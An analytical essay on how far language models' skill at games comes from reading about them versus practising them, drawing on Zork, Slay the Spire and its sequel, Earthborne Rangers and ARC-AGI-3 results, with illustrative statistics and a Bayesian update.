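A model can become familiar with a game by reading about it or by playing it. It reads rulebooks, strategy guides, forum threads and complete walkthroughs during pretraining, and plays during reinforcement learning. In Saltmarsh, the imaginary card game, reading could teach a model to keep a lantern in hand, while playing would teach it when to stop waiting and bank the row. A model can have read a lot about a game it has never played, and it isn't obvious how far either kind of experience helps with a different game.

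### Zork, a famous game that chatbots played badly

Zork is a text adventure that programmers at MIT released in 1977. The program describes a place, the player types a command such as "open mailbox", and the program describes what happens. Players explore an underground empire and carry treasures back to a trophy case, scoring up to 350 points.

Zork I is perhaps the most famous text game, so models have had ample opportunity to read about it. *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT, when asked about the game, correctly named its publisher and the year of its commercial release, and agreed to supply a walkthrough.

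*Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested whether newer chatbots could use such knowledge to score points. A script connected versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to the game, with up to 500 moves per run and the whole conversation in context. On average, the models scored fewer than 35 points, less than 10% of the total. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75.

Half of the runs used a short prompt, and the rest also included guidance from the original manual on commands, the rules of combat, the purpose of the trophy case and general puzzle-solving. Neither the extra guidance nor extended thinking made a visible difference. Five runs per setting are too few to rule out a modest effect, but a large one would probably have shown up.

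ChatGPT kept returning to a mailbox it had already emptied. Claude, lost in a maze, remarked that the maze "has a specific solution", but then considered dropping objects to mark its path. In one run it dropped its lantern as a marker and later walked into a dark area without a light. In another, it left a painting and a bag behind to climb a chimney, reached the trophy case with no treasure, and went back down through a trap door that had already locked behind it once.

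One reason reading might help so little is that a walkthrough lists commands that work when followed from the first move, with little about how to recover from a mistake. A model that remembers each step with 99% accuracy has only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 steps without a slip. After the first slip, it has to keep track of where it is, what it is carrying and what it has already tried, habits that practice would train directly.

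Gerrits could not rule out that the models had seen walkthroughs, but took their low scores as a sign of little or no contamination. Inferring what a model has read from how well it plays is circular in the way discussed earlier. Claude's remark about the maze may reflect some exposure to the solution, although Gerrits points out that any maze has a solution.

The test conditions also made the game harder for the chatbots. A run ended if the player died, and the prompts told the models to reply with only a command, so the conversation contained no visible plans. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about a third as much when the harness discarded its reasoning between moves, and losing their reasoning may have lowered the chatbots' scores here too. Gerrits had no human players for comparison, so it is unclear how many points a newcomer would earn in 500 moves.

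Advice had a similar effect in tests of other text adventures. BetaNews' *Can AI master classic text adventures?* (2025) describes an experiment by the blog Entropic Thoughts, which gave models a fixed number of turns to reach early milestones in up to seven games. Hints had surprisingly little effect because models tended to return to unproductive habits. A structured prompt that kept them focused on clear goals and relevant clues did help. Scores also varied widely between runs, from zero to over 70% in one open-ended game, so results from a handful of runs can easily mislead.

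A later result suggests that models can solve a text adventure without having published text about it. *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, a blog post by derekjames, describes a ten-room game he wrote from scratch as a private test. The player has to find three keys and work out how a crank turns one of the rooms. Claude Opus 5 solved it. No walkthrough had been published, though the blogger had been writing about the game since April 2026. The game is far smaller than Zork, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but an older Claude model got lost in Zork even though that game is very well documented.

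Retesting current models on Zork would be more informative than retesting them on most old benchmarks, because the amount of text about the game has probably changed little since Gerrits's experiment. People had already been writing about it for decades. If a new model scored 200 points, more training text about Zork would be an unlikely explanation.

### Practice without reading

Specialised game engines show what practice alone can do. One of them plays Slay the Spire, a single-player computer card game. The player climbs a tower, fights enemies with a deck of cards and picks a new card after each victory. After a defeat, the player starts again from the bottom. The map, enemies and cards on offer change with each run, so nobody can win by memorising moves. Players can raise the difficulty through levels called Ascensions.

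*Amber Eye*, by the hobbyist 8e9f, describes an engine for the original game that began with almost no knowledge of its mechanics. A neural network estimates which moves look promising and how good a position is, a search explores possible continuations, and the network learns from the results of finished games. The engine played about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer. At an hour per game, a person would need nearly 1,600 years to play that many. The engine won 90 of a sample of 100 games with one character at Ascension 20, the highest level.

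Researchers have since built a similar system for the sequel, Slay the Spire 2, and describe it in *AlphaDefect* (2026). According to AUTOMATON's *An AI That Can Clear Slay the Spire 2's Ascension 10 80% of the Time*, it learned from 14.2 billion decisions. At Ascension 10, the player earns less and faces stronger enemies and two final bosses in a row. The researchers trained a separate network for each of the game's six characters, so the system's success didn't depend on skill with one character transferring to another. This isn't evidence that such skill fails to transfer, since the researchers may have found separate networks easier.

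The two engines didn't need a strategy guide, but they can't play anything else. Frontier models, by contrast, have been trained on text about almost every popular game, though only their developers know which games they have practised.

### A sequel that is almost the same game

Slay the Spire 2 is close to a natural experiment on transfer. It was released on 5 March 2026 (Gadget, *‘Slay the Spire 2’ enters Early Access*, 2026). Training data that ended before that date could include years of discussion of the original game, but hardly anything about how to play the sequel. In *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, ndwang (2026) chose the game as a test of Claude for much the same reason.

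Slay the Spire 2 is very similar to the original. Three of its five launch characters return from the first game, and according to PC Gamer's *After beating Slay the Spire 2 with an 8 year old deck*, they start with the same cards as before. The reviewer won on the first attempt with a deck much like one that had beaten the original eight years earlier, then won again with several other old strategies. This experienced player's skills transferred almost completely, at least at the starting difficulty.

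Early results for models were much worse. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports that frontier models in an assessment called AGI-Eval won no games in any of five setups. People win 16% of their games at the lowest difficulty, according to the developers. This is probably a low bar, because players unlock harder levels by winning, so beginners are overrepresented at the lowest level. A score of zero also means little unless the models played many games. A player with a 16% chance of winning would lose ten games in a row about 17% of the time, but fifty in a row only about once in 6,000 attempts.

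Models were also poor at the original Slay the Spire, so the sequel's new cards and enemies may not fully explain these failures. According to *AlphaDefect*, *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers* (2024) found that language-model agents played the original worse than the average person but struggled in much the same places. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of twelve video games for language-model agents, includes the game to test how well agents reason about strategic choices over many steps when chance plays a part. In October 2026, Epoch AI wrote that only months earlier frontier models could "barely beat" Slay the Spire.

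If a model almost never wins at either game, its familiarity gap between them is close to zero, and the sequel's newness explains very little of its failure. Years of strategy had been published for the original, but the models had apparently gained little skill from reading it. This matches the Zork results. The PC Gamer reviewer had played for hundreds of hours, which the models may not have done.

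### Better memory, then much better scores

Some of the early failures came from how the models had to keep track of a run. A run involves hundreds of decisions, and most agents add every observation and action to a record until it is too long for the model or the useful parts become hard to find. *AgenticSTS* (2026) instead builds a new prompt for each decision. According to The Decoder, the prompt has five parts: fixed instructions, the current state and permitted actions, relevant game rules, summaries of earlier runs, and a library of tactical advice for recurring situations.

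At the lowest difficulty, the agent won 3 of 10 games without the memory layers and 6 of 10 with the library of advice. This is weak evidence that the library helps, because if the nine wins had fallen at random across the 20 games, a gap at least this large would have appeared more than a third of the time. In a separate result on learning during the task, agents that kept memories between runs reached Ascension levels 6 to 8, while those without them stopped at levels 2 to 4.

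*AlphaDefect* also mentions DemoEvolve, a method that uses recordings of human play to guide changes to an agent's harness. When the agent played the Ironclad, one of the returning characters, DemoEvolve raised the average floor it reached from 18.17 to 28.83. The researchers measured this on random arrangements of the game that they had not used to develop the harness, so the agent had not simply learned particular maps. All of these games were Slay the Spire 2, so the result doesn't show whether the improved harness would help with another card game.

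Epoch AI then measured a large improvement with SpireClimb, a benchmark that covers *Slay the Spire* and its sequel, and published the results on 14 October. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, Chen (2026) reports that frontier models now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. The headline figures don't separate the two games.

| Player | Game | Difficulty | Games won |
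|---|---|---|---|
| People, by the developers' figures | Sequel | Lowest | 16% |
| *AgenticSTS*, without memory layers | Sequel | Lowest | 3 of 10 |
| *AgenticSTS*, with library of advice | Sequel | Lowest | 6 of 10 |
| Frontier models in SpireClimb | Both | Easiest | Over 90% |
| Frontier models in SpireClimb | Both | Hardest | Up to 20% |
| *AlphaDefect* | Sequel | Ascension 10 | About 80% |
| Amber Eye | Original | Ascension 20 | 90 of 100 |

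The rows come from different tests, so only large differences are meaningful. The gap between 20% and the specialised engines' 80% or 90% is large enough to suggest that millions of practice games still provide something that general ability does not. But the engines also have an advantage in searching ahead, with Amber Eye examining up to 262,000 positions before each move.

Exposure to the game during training could explain part of the rise in frontier models' scores. By May 2026, players had built an online database of Slay the Spire 2, and programmers had published tools that let a language model control the game. A developer who wanted to train a model on it would have had much of the necessary software for free. Models with later cutoff dates may also have read months of strategy advice, though the earlier results for the original game give little reason to think this helped much.

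The other main possibility is that skill at one game transfers to others. Scores on Earthborne Rangers and ARC-AGI-3 rose over roughly the same months as scores on Slay the Spire, and neither game has much in common with it beyond long sequences of decisions. If developers had bought training data for Slay the Spire alone, the other two scores should not have risen. But all three increases could also be explained by developers buying data for many kinds of games, or by a general improvement in reasoning and memory.

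The sequel has also changed since its release. PC Gamer's *Slay the Spire 2 adds end-of-run badges* describes one of several updates, in which the developers rebalanced cards and replaced the penalty at Ascension 6. Players at that level now pay more to remove cards from their decks, instead of finding fewer places to rest. Win rates from March and October therefore come from slightly different versions of the game, although balance changes of this size can hardly explain a rise from almost nothing to 90%.

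### How the two games could measure transfer

Comparing characters within the sequel would make better use of this natural experiment than comparing the sequel with the original, because the rules, the map and most enemies are the same whichever character the player chooses. The Ironclad, the Silent and the Defect return from the first game, while the Necrobinder and the Regent are new. A model that relies on having read about or practised the first game should do worse with the new characters.

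The tester would have to account for some characters being stronger than others. Suppose a model wins 60% of its games with returning characters and 35% with new ones, while people who have never played either game win 20% and 15%. Subtracting the people's 5-point drop from the model's 25-point drop leaves a familiarity gap of 20 points.

The difficulty setting also affects whether a test can detect a gap between old and new characters. At the easiest setting, a model that wins 95% of games with every character would show no gap, even if it had learned far more about the old ones. At the hardest, a weak model would lose with all of them. A level at which the model wins about half its games leaves room for a difference in either direction.

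A second comparison would be with experienced players of the original, such as the PC Gamer reviewer, who should also do better with the returning characters at first. If a model's drop from returning to new characters were no larger than theirs, its knowledge of the old characters would be transferring about as well as an experienced person's. This comparison is more demanding than one between a well-read model and complete beginners, and arguably fairer.

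### Training on some games and playing others

The most direct way to measure transfer is to train a model on some games and test it on different ones. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) did this on a small scale. It adapts well-known video games, including platform games, puzzles and a detective story, and gives models optional modules for perception, memory and reasoning. These modules help distinguish a model that plays badly from one that only misreads the screen.

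Reinforcement learning on games improved the models' performance on games with different settings and on two tasks that aren't video games. One was Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which the solver rearranges stacks by moving one block at a time. The other was WebShop, in which an agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a description.

The improvement on Blocksworld isn't very surprising, because many puzzle games also require moving objects in the right order. WebShop is more interesting because it shares no rules with puzzle games, but both require an agent to take a series of actions, observe the results and stay focused on a goal. Practice on games may have strengthened those general habits, which the chatbots lacked in Zork.

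That would make transfer between games easier than the transfer between mathematical methods that Sun and colleagues looked for, where a new kind of problem often required an idea that training had never rewarded. It would also explain how a model could improve at an unfamiliar card game without having seen anything like its cards. *lmgame-Bench* shows that such transfer can happen, but not how much of frontier models' progress comes from it.

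### The claim that language models fail at unseen games

The games researcher Julian Togelius argued in early 2026 that language models almost certainly fail at games they haven't seen. This fitted the evidence at the time. The Decoder reported that no frontier model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March, and the Zork study had just shown that chatbots failed even at a game they had probably read about.

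Taken literally, the claim is now false, because GPT-6 Astra did well on the withheld ARC-AGI-3 games in September with either harness. It had not seen those games unless they leaked.

One can still defend the weaker claim that models can play unseen games of a familiar type but fail at unfamiliar types. Developers may have trained on thousands of imitations of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and Claude Opus 5 improved much less on Ning's private puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who defends this claim should say in advance which games count as a new type.

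Two of Astra's other successes don't bear on the claim, because both involve famous games. Notebookcheck reports that Astra finished Portal, a first-person puzzle game, in about 24 hours of recorded play. The run took about 3,300 tool calls and cost less than $600. The game paused whenever Astra needed to think, so Astra never had to react in real time.

The other game is Balatro, a popular card game loosely based on poker. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot* describes a bot that won several times on one of the game's hardest combinations of settings. Astra made the strategic decisions and Python programs did the calculations. The bot's creator first said that it won reliably, then conceded that "reliably" "might be a strong word", and players who watched it noticed some odd blunders.

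Unlike the Zork chatbots, Astra could use whatever it knew about these games to play them competently. The harness also helped, by removing the time pressure in Portal and much of the arithmetic in Balatro. Measuring how much familiarity itself contributed would require testing Astra on a new game of the same difficulty, with the same pauses and programs.

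## The argument that companies have not prioritised niche games

Epoch AI's July argument takes only three sentences in the original and leaves some of its reasoning unstated. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier models play an obscure board game badly.
2. Focused training would make them play it much better.
3. AI companies haven't given their models that training.
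4. Therefore, the bad play shows that training distributions still limit what AI systems can do.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if we also assume that missing training is the main cause of the poor play. A model could lack the training but play badly for another reason, such as poor note-taking.

### Checking the premises

July's results support the premise that models played badly, since none came close to the expert's score. But an expert is a demanding comparison, and board games may also favour people, because designers test them on people until people can learn them. The later human study largely resolves this objection. Epoch AI dates above-median performance from the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, which implies that July's models had not reached the median participant. The premise was therefore probably true in July, although it no longer holds for the best models.

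The premise that training would help is also plausible. The game has an exact score, and models already complete some objectives, so their attempts differ enough for reinforcement learning to work. The main practical difficulty is the length of a playthrough. A model that fills its 250,000-token context twice uses 500,000 tokens, so 64 attempts would use 32 million. It is also hard to tell from the final score which of the many decisions helped. A developer could reduce both problems by training on single in-game days and rewarding low fatigue.

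However, training would help with almost any weakness, whether a model struggles with a game because it is unfamiliar or because it is hard. A higher score on Earthborne Rangers after training would therefore show that the weakness can be fixed, but not what caused it. A better experiment would give a model the same amount of training on Earthborne Rangers and on a famous game that newcomers find equally hard. If unfamiliarity is the problem, the training should help much more with Earthborne Rangers.

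### What companies disclose, and what they stand to gain

The premise about companies' priorities is the hardest to check because companies say more about testing models on games than about training them on games. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* describes Game Arena, a public platform from Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle that compares models at chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of deception. The platform shows that Google cares about games, but not which games its models were trained on. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their ARC-AGI-3 scores also left this unclear for their own models.

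Epoch's guess is reasonable for the period before July. Skill at Earthborne Rangers has almost no commercial value, and it didn't count towards any public ranking. Since Epoch published the benchmark, each new model's score has appeared on a public leaderboard. Good scores on games can be useful publicity, and OpenAI listed Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 among the main results in its launch announcement. The Decoder also reported a $2 million prize for matching untrained people on that benchmark, although frontier models can't compete for it.

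Astra came out only about two months after Epoch AI published its test, which left little time to train on Earthborne Rangers itself. Epoch AI doesn't distribute the game's copyrighted material, so Astra's developer would first have had to make or buy a digital version. But the developer could have trained Astra on many other card games before Epoch AI published the test, and this might have helped nearly as much.

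### Reassurance and limit

Epoch's conclusion can sound reassuring. If models play an obscure game badly only because nobody has trained them on it, developers can fix the weakness cheaply. At the prices Barber and Denain heard, 1,000 training tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, a small sum for a frontier developer.

The same conclusion can also describe a serious limit, because a system that needs separate training for each new task hasn't generalised. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports a version of this view from Julian Togelius and colleagues, who argue that game-playing systems become extremely good at one specific task and that even a small change to a game's design can make them fail.

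Both readings can be true because the reassuring one is about the cost of closing a single gap, and the limiting one is about how many gaps there are. Suppose 1,000 new kinds of task appear each year, and developers take six months to add training for each. About 500 will then be missing from the training data at any time, even if adding each one costs almost nothing. Better transfer would reduce that number, but cheaper data wouldn't unless it also made developers faster.

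Some gaps will also never be worth closing. If teaching a model a company's in-house procedure would require $200,000 of training data and save the company only $50,000, nobody will pay for the data.

The reassuring reading also depends on having an easy way to score attempts. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks based on its own work, and no model reliably met its standards. The models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and fell short when they had to design informative experiments or interpret results. It is much harder to write a program that recognises an informative experiment than one that counts completed objectives in a board game. Open-ended tasks may also simply be harder, so the experiment doesn't prove that missing training is responsible, but it suggests that closing the gap for a whole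 job could take far more resources than closing it for a board game.

### Other explanations for a low score

Each possible cause of July's low scores makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Missing training | Models do better on a famous game that newcomers find equally hard |
| Difficulty | Models do just as badly on an equally hard famous game |
| Poor notes and compaction | Models start reasonably well but don't improve, and good notes from someone else help a lot |
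| Too little exploration | Models that try more decks score higher |
| Weak elicitation | The same model scores much higher with other tools or another harness |

Difficulty probably explains much of the poor performance, since earlier frontier models also played the much better-known Slay the Spire badly. But nobody has matched the two games for difficulty.

The flat scores and confused notes in July fit the note-taking explanation. But the models still scored far below the expert even with Epoch's first strategy guide, so poor notes were probably not the only problem.

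Epoch AI found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Opus 4.1, even though Opus 4.1 tried far more decks. Exploring more decks may still help, but it was not enough to make up for Opus 4.1's lower general capability.

Practice against strong opponents may matter more than varied practice. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each model an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft and to test it in practice matches. The best predictor of a model's final score was how much it practised against the seven strongest opponents. This is only a correlation, and a model that programs better may finish a working version sooner and have more time to practise.

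Elicitation matters a lot on ARC-AGI-3, but July's experiments with other harnesses suggested it matters less on Earthborne Rangers. Epoch could test this further by running GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in its newer multi-agent harness. A large improvement would mean the July tests had underestimated these models.

These explanations can overlap with missing training. For example, a model might take poor notes because its training rarely rewarded good ones. That would be a gap in the training distribution, but closing it would help with nearly every long task, not just one board game.

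### General ability and the rise in scores

If the later rise in scores came from training models specifically on Earthborne Rangers, those models should do better at it than their general ability predicts, and their scores on similar games should lag behind. If the rise came from better general ability, scores on all these games should rise together.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general ability, uses the results of models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

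The values up to Claude Fable 5 in this table come from a dataset by Epoch AI, and the later ones from Mantell and Stewart:

| Model | ECI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon | 166 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 168 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 |

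On Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra scores about 10 points higher than GPT-5.5, which had one of the flat learning curves in July. Frontier scores have recently risen by 14 points a year, so the difference is about nine months of progress. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by METR, which evaluates AI agents. If that still holds, a 10-point gain would mean tasks four times as long.

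An improvement of this size could produce a dramatic rise on one benchmark without any special training. Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark's scores. An invented curve for Earthborne Rangers shows the effect:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ECI − 165) ÷ 5))

With these illustrative numbers, a model at 158.7 would score 22%, or about 5 of the 21 objectives. A model at 169 would score 69%, or more than 14. The jump looks sudden because both models are near the steep part of the curve. Rapid improvement alone is therefore weak evidence of targeted training, and a score above the curve would be stronger evidence.

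GPT-5.5 scores more than 5 points higher than GPT-5.2 on the index, which measures general ability. If the two were about equally good at Earthborne Rangers, as Epoch thought possible in July, GPT-5.5 would be lower than GPT-5.2 relative to the trend line on Epoch's plot.

Astra probably scored well above the line in its first runs, since Epoch AI describes its score as a "massive spike" that involved the card Epoch later banned. Epoch plans to test new models with and without the card, which will show how much each model's score depends on it.

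A model's position on the plot can also depend on the test settings. GPT-5.5 gained 13.3 percentage points from a lower compaction threshold. On the invented curve, starting from 22%, that gain corresponds to more than 3 points on the index, which is more than the difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.

Even a reliable position above the line wouldn't prove that a developer had targeted the game, because the model might just be unusually good at long card games. A model could also fall below the line on Earthborne Rangers without being bad at unfamiliar tasks, because its index score might overstate its general ability. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks, which would inflate their index scores.

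### Whether similar games lagged behind

Scores on similar games don't seem to have lagged. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra wins 98% of its games of the original Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty. At the hardest settings, they also give results for the 2026 sequel, which should be less familiar to models:

| Player | Original, hardest setting | Sequel, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
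| Top human players (estimates) | 85% | 95% |

The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, and top players' win rate is 10 percentage points higher on it. Astra's is 18 points higher. If Astra's skill depended heavily on familiarity with the original, it should have gained less than the human players. This comparison doesn't properly measure the familiarity gap, because the players are experts rather than newcomers, and a one-point gain may not represent the same improvement at a 17% win rate as at 85%. But it provides no evidence that the sequel's newness hurts Astra's performance.

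A model that had trained on Earthborne Rangers itself should play well from the start and have relatively little left to learn from practice. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from practice in one of Epoch's experimental settings, which is more than one would expect from a model that had already trained on thousands of games.

However, general ability doesn't explain all the differences between models. Opus 5.5 and Astra have the same index score, but Astra did clearly better in McPheeters's StarCraft test, where Opus 5.5 was level with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. On the hardest setting of the original Slay the Spire, only Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, of the tested models, won more than a tiny share of games. OpenAI may have trained its models on more games, or its models may be stronger in abilities that a single index score doesn't show.

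### Four abilities instead of one

A reanalysis of benchmark data from September 2026 looked for such hidden differences. Most people do almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single ranking can represent both, so the reanalysis gives each model or group of people four ability scores. A formula of this kind predicts a test result:

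expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

Each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, and each a is the weight of that ability on the test. b is the test's difficulty, and g is the score from random guessing. The S-shaped function σ keeps the result between g and 1. On a puzzle test, for instance, the weight on scientific knowledge might be close to zero, so knowing more chemistry wouldn't raise a model's score much.

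The researchers named each ability after the tests that depend on it most. For fluid intelligence, these are mainly abstract puzzles, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The other abilities are scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that require a series of actions), and older question-answering tests. The best models outperformed every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning. In the main version of the results, they had probably passed average people on fluid intelligence but were still behind experts.

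This suggests another explanation for July's low scores. Earthborne Rangers probably depends mostly on fluid intelligence and agentic capabilities. A model could have a high overall index because it knows a lot of science, yet play the game badly because it is weaker at solving new problems. Its score would then fall below the trend line even though its training had no gap specific to this game.

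The estimates of the four abilities are uncertain because the data contains only about 6% of the possible combinations of test-takers and tests. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new releases in a model family usually improve on older ones. Even then, 4 of the 10 runs of the analysis gave a different result, with the best models still below the average person on fluid intelligence.

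Higher fluid-intelligence scores don't necessarily mean models have become better at unfamiliar problems in general. The ARC-AGI puzzles are famous, so developers have good reason to train on similar ones. If they do, the score partly measures how well that training worked.

### An illustrative update

Bayes' theorem shows how far a rise across several games should change someone's view. Suppose they consider three explanations for the higher scores on Earthborne Rangers. Developers may have trained models on that game or close copies of it, trained them on many kinds of game, or improved their general ability without much game training. The evidence is that scores on Earthborne Rangers, Slay the Spire and ARC-AGI-3 all rose within a few months. Every number in this table is illustrative:

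| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of this evidence if true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on this game | 30% | 20% | 9% |
| Training on many games | 30% | 90% | 39% |
| General improvement | 40% | 90% | 52% |

The final column is each starting probability multiplied by the chance of the evidence, then divided by the sum of the three products. For training on this game, the product is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. The three products add up to 0.06 + 0.27 + 0.36 = 0.69, so the final probability is 0.06 ÷ 0.69, or about 9%.

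The 20% is the most debatable number, because developers might have trained models on all three games separately. Raising it to 60% would lower the probability of training on this game only from 30% to 22%.

Training on many games and general improvement both predict that the scores will rise together, so the evidence leaves the ratio of their probabilities at three to four. Distinguishing them would require tests on unfamiliar tasks that aren't games, where training on many games should help less than general improvement would.
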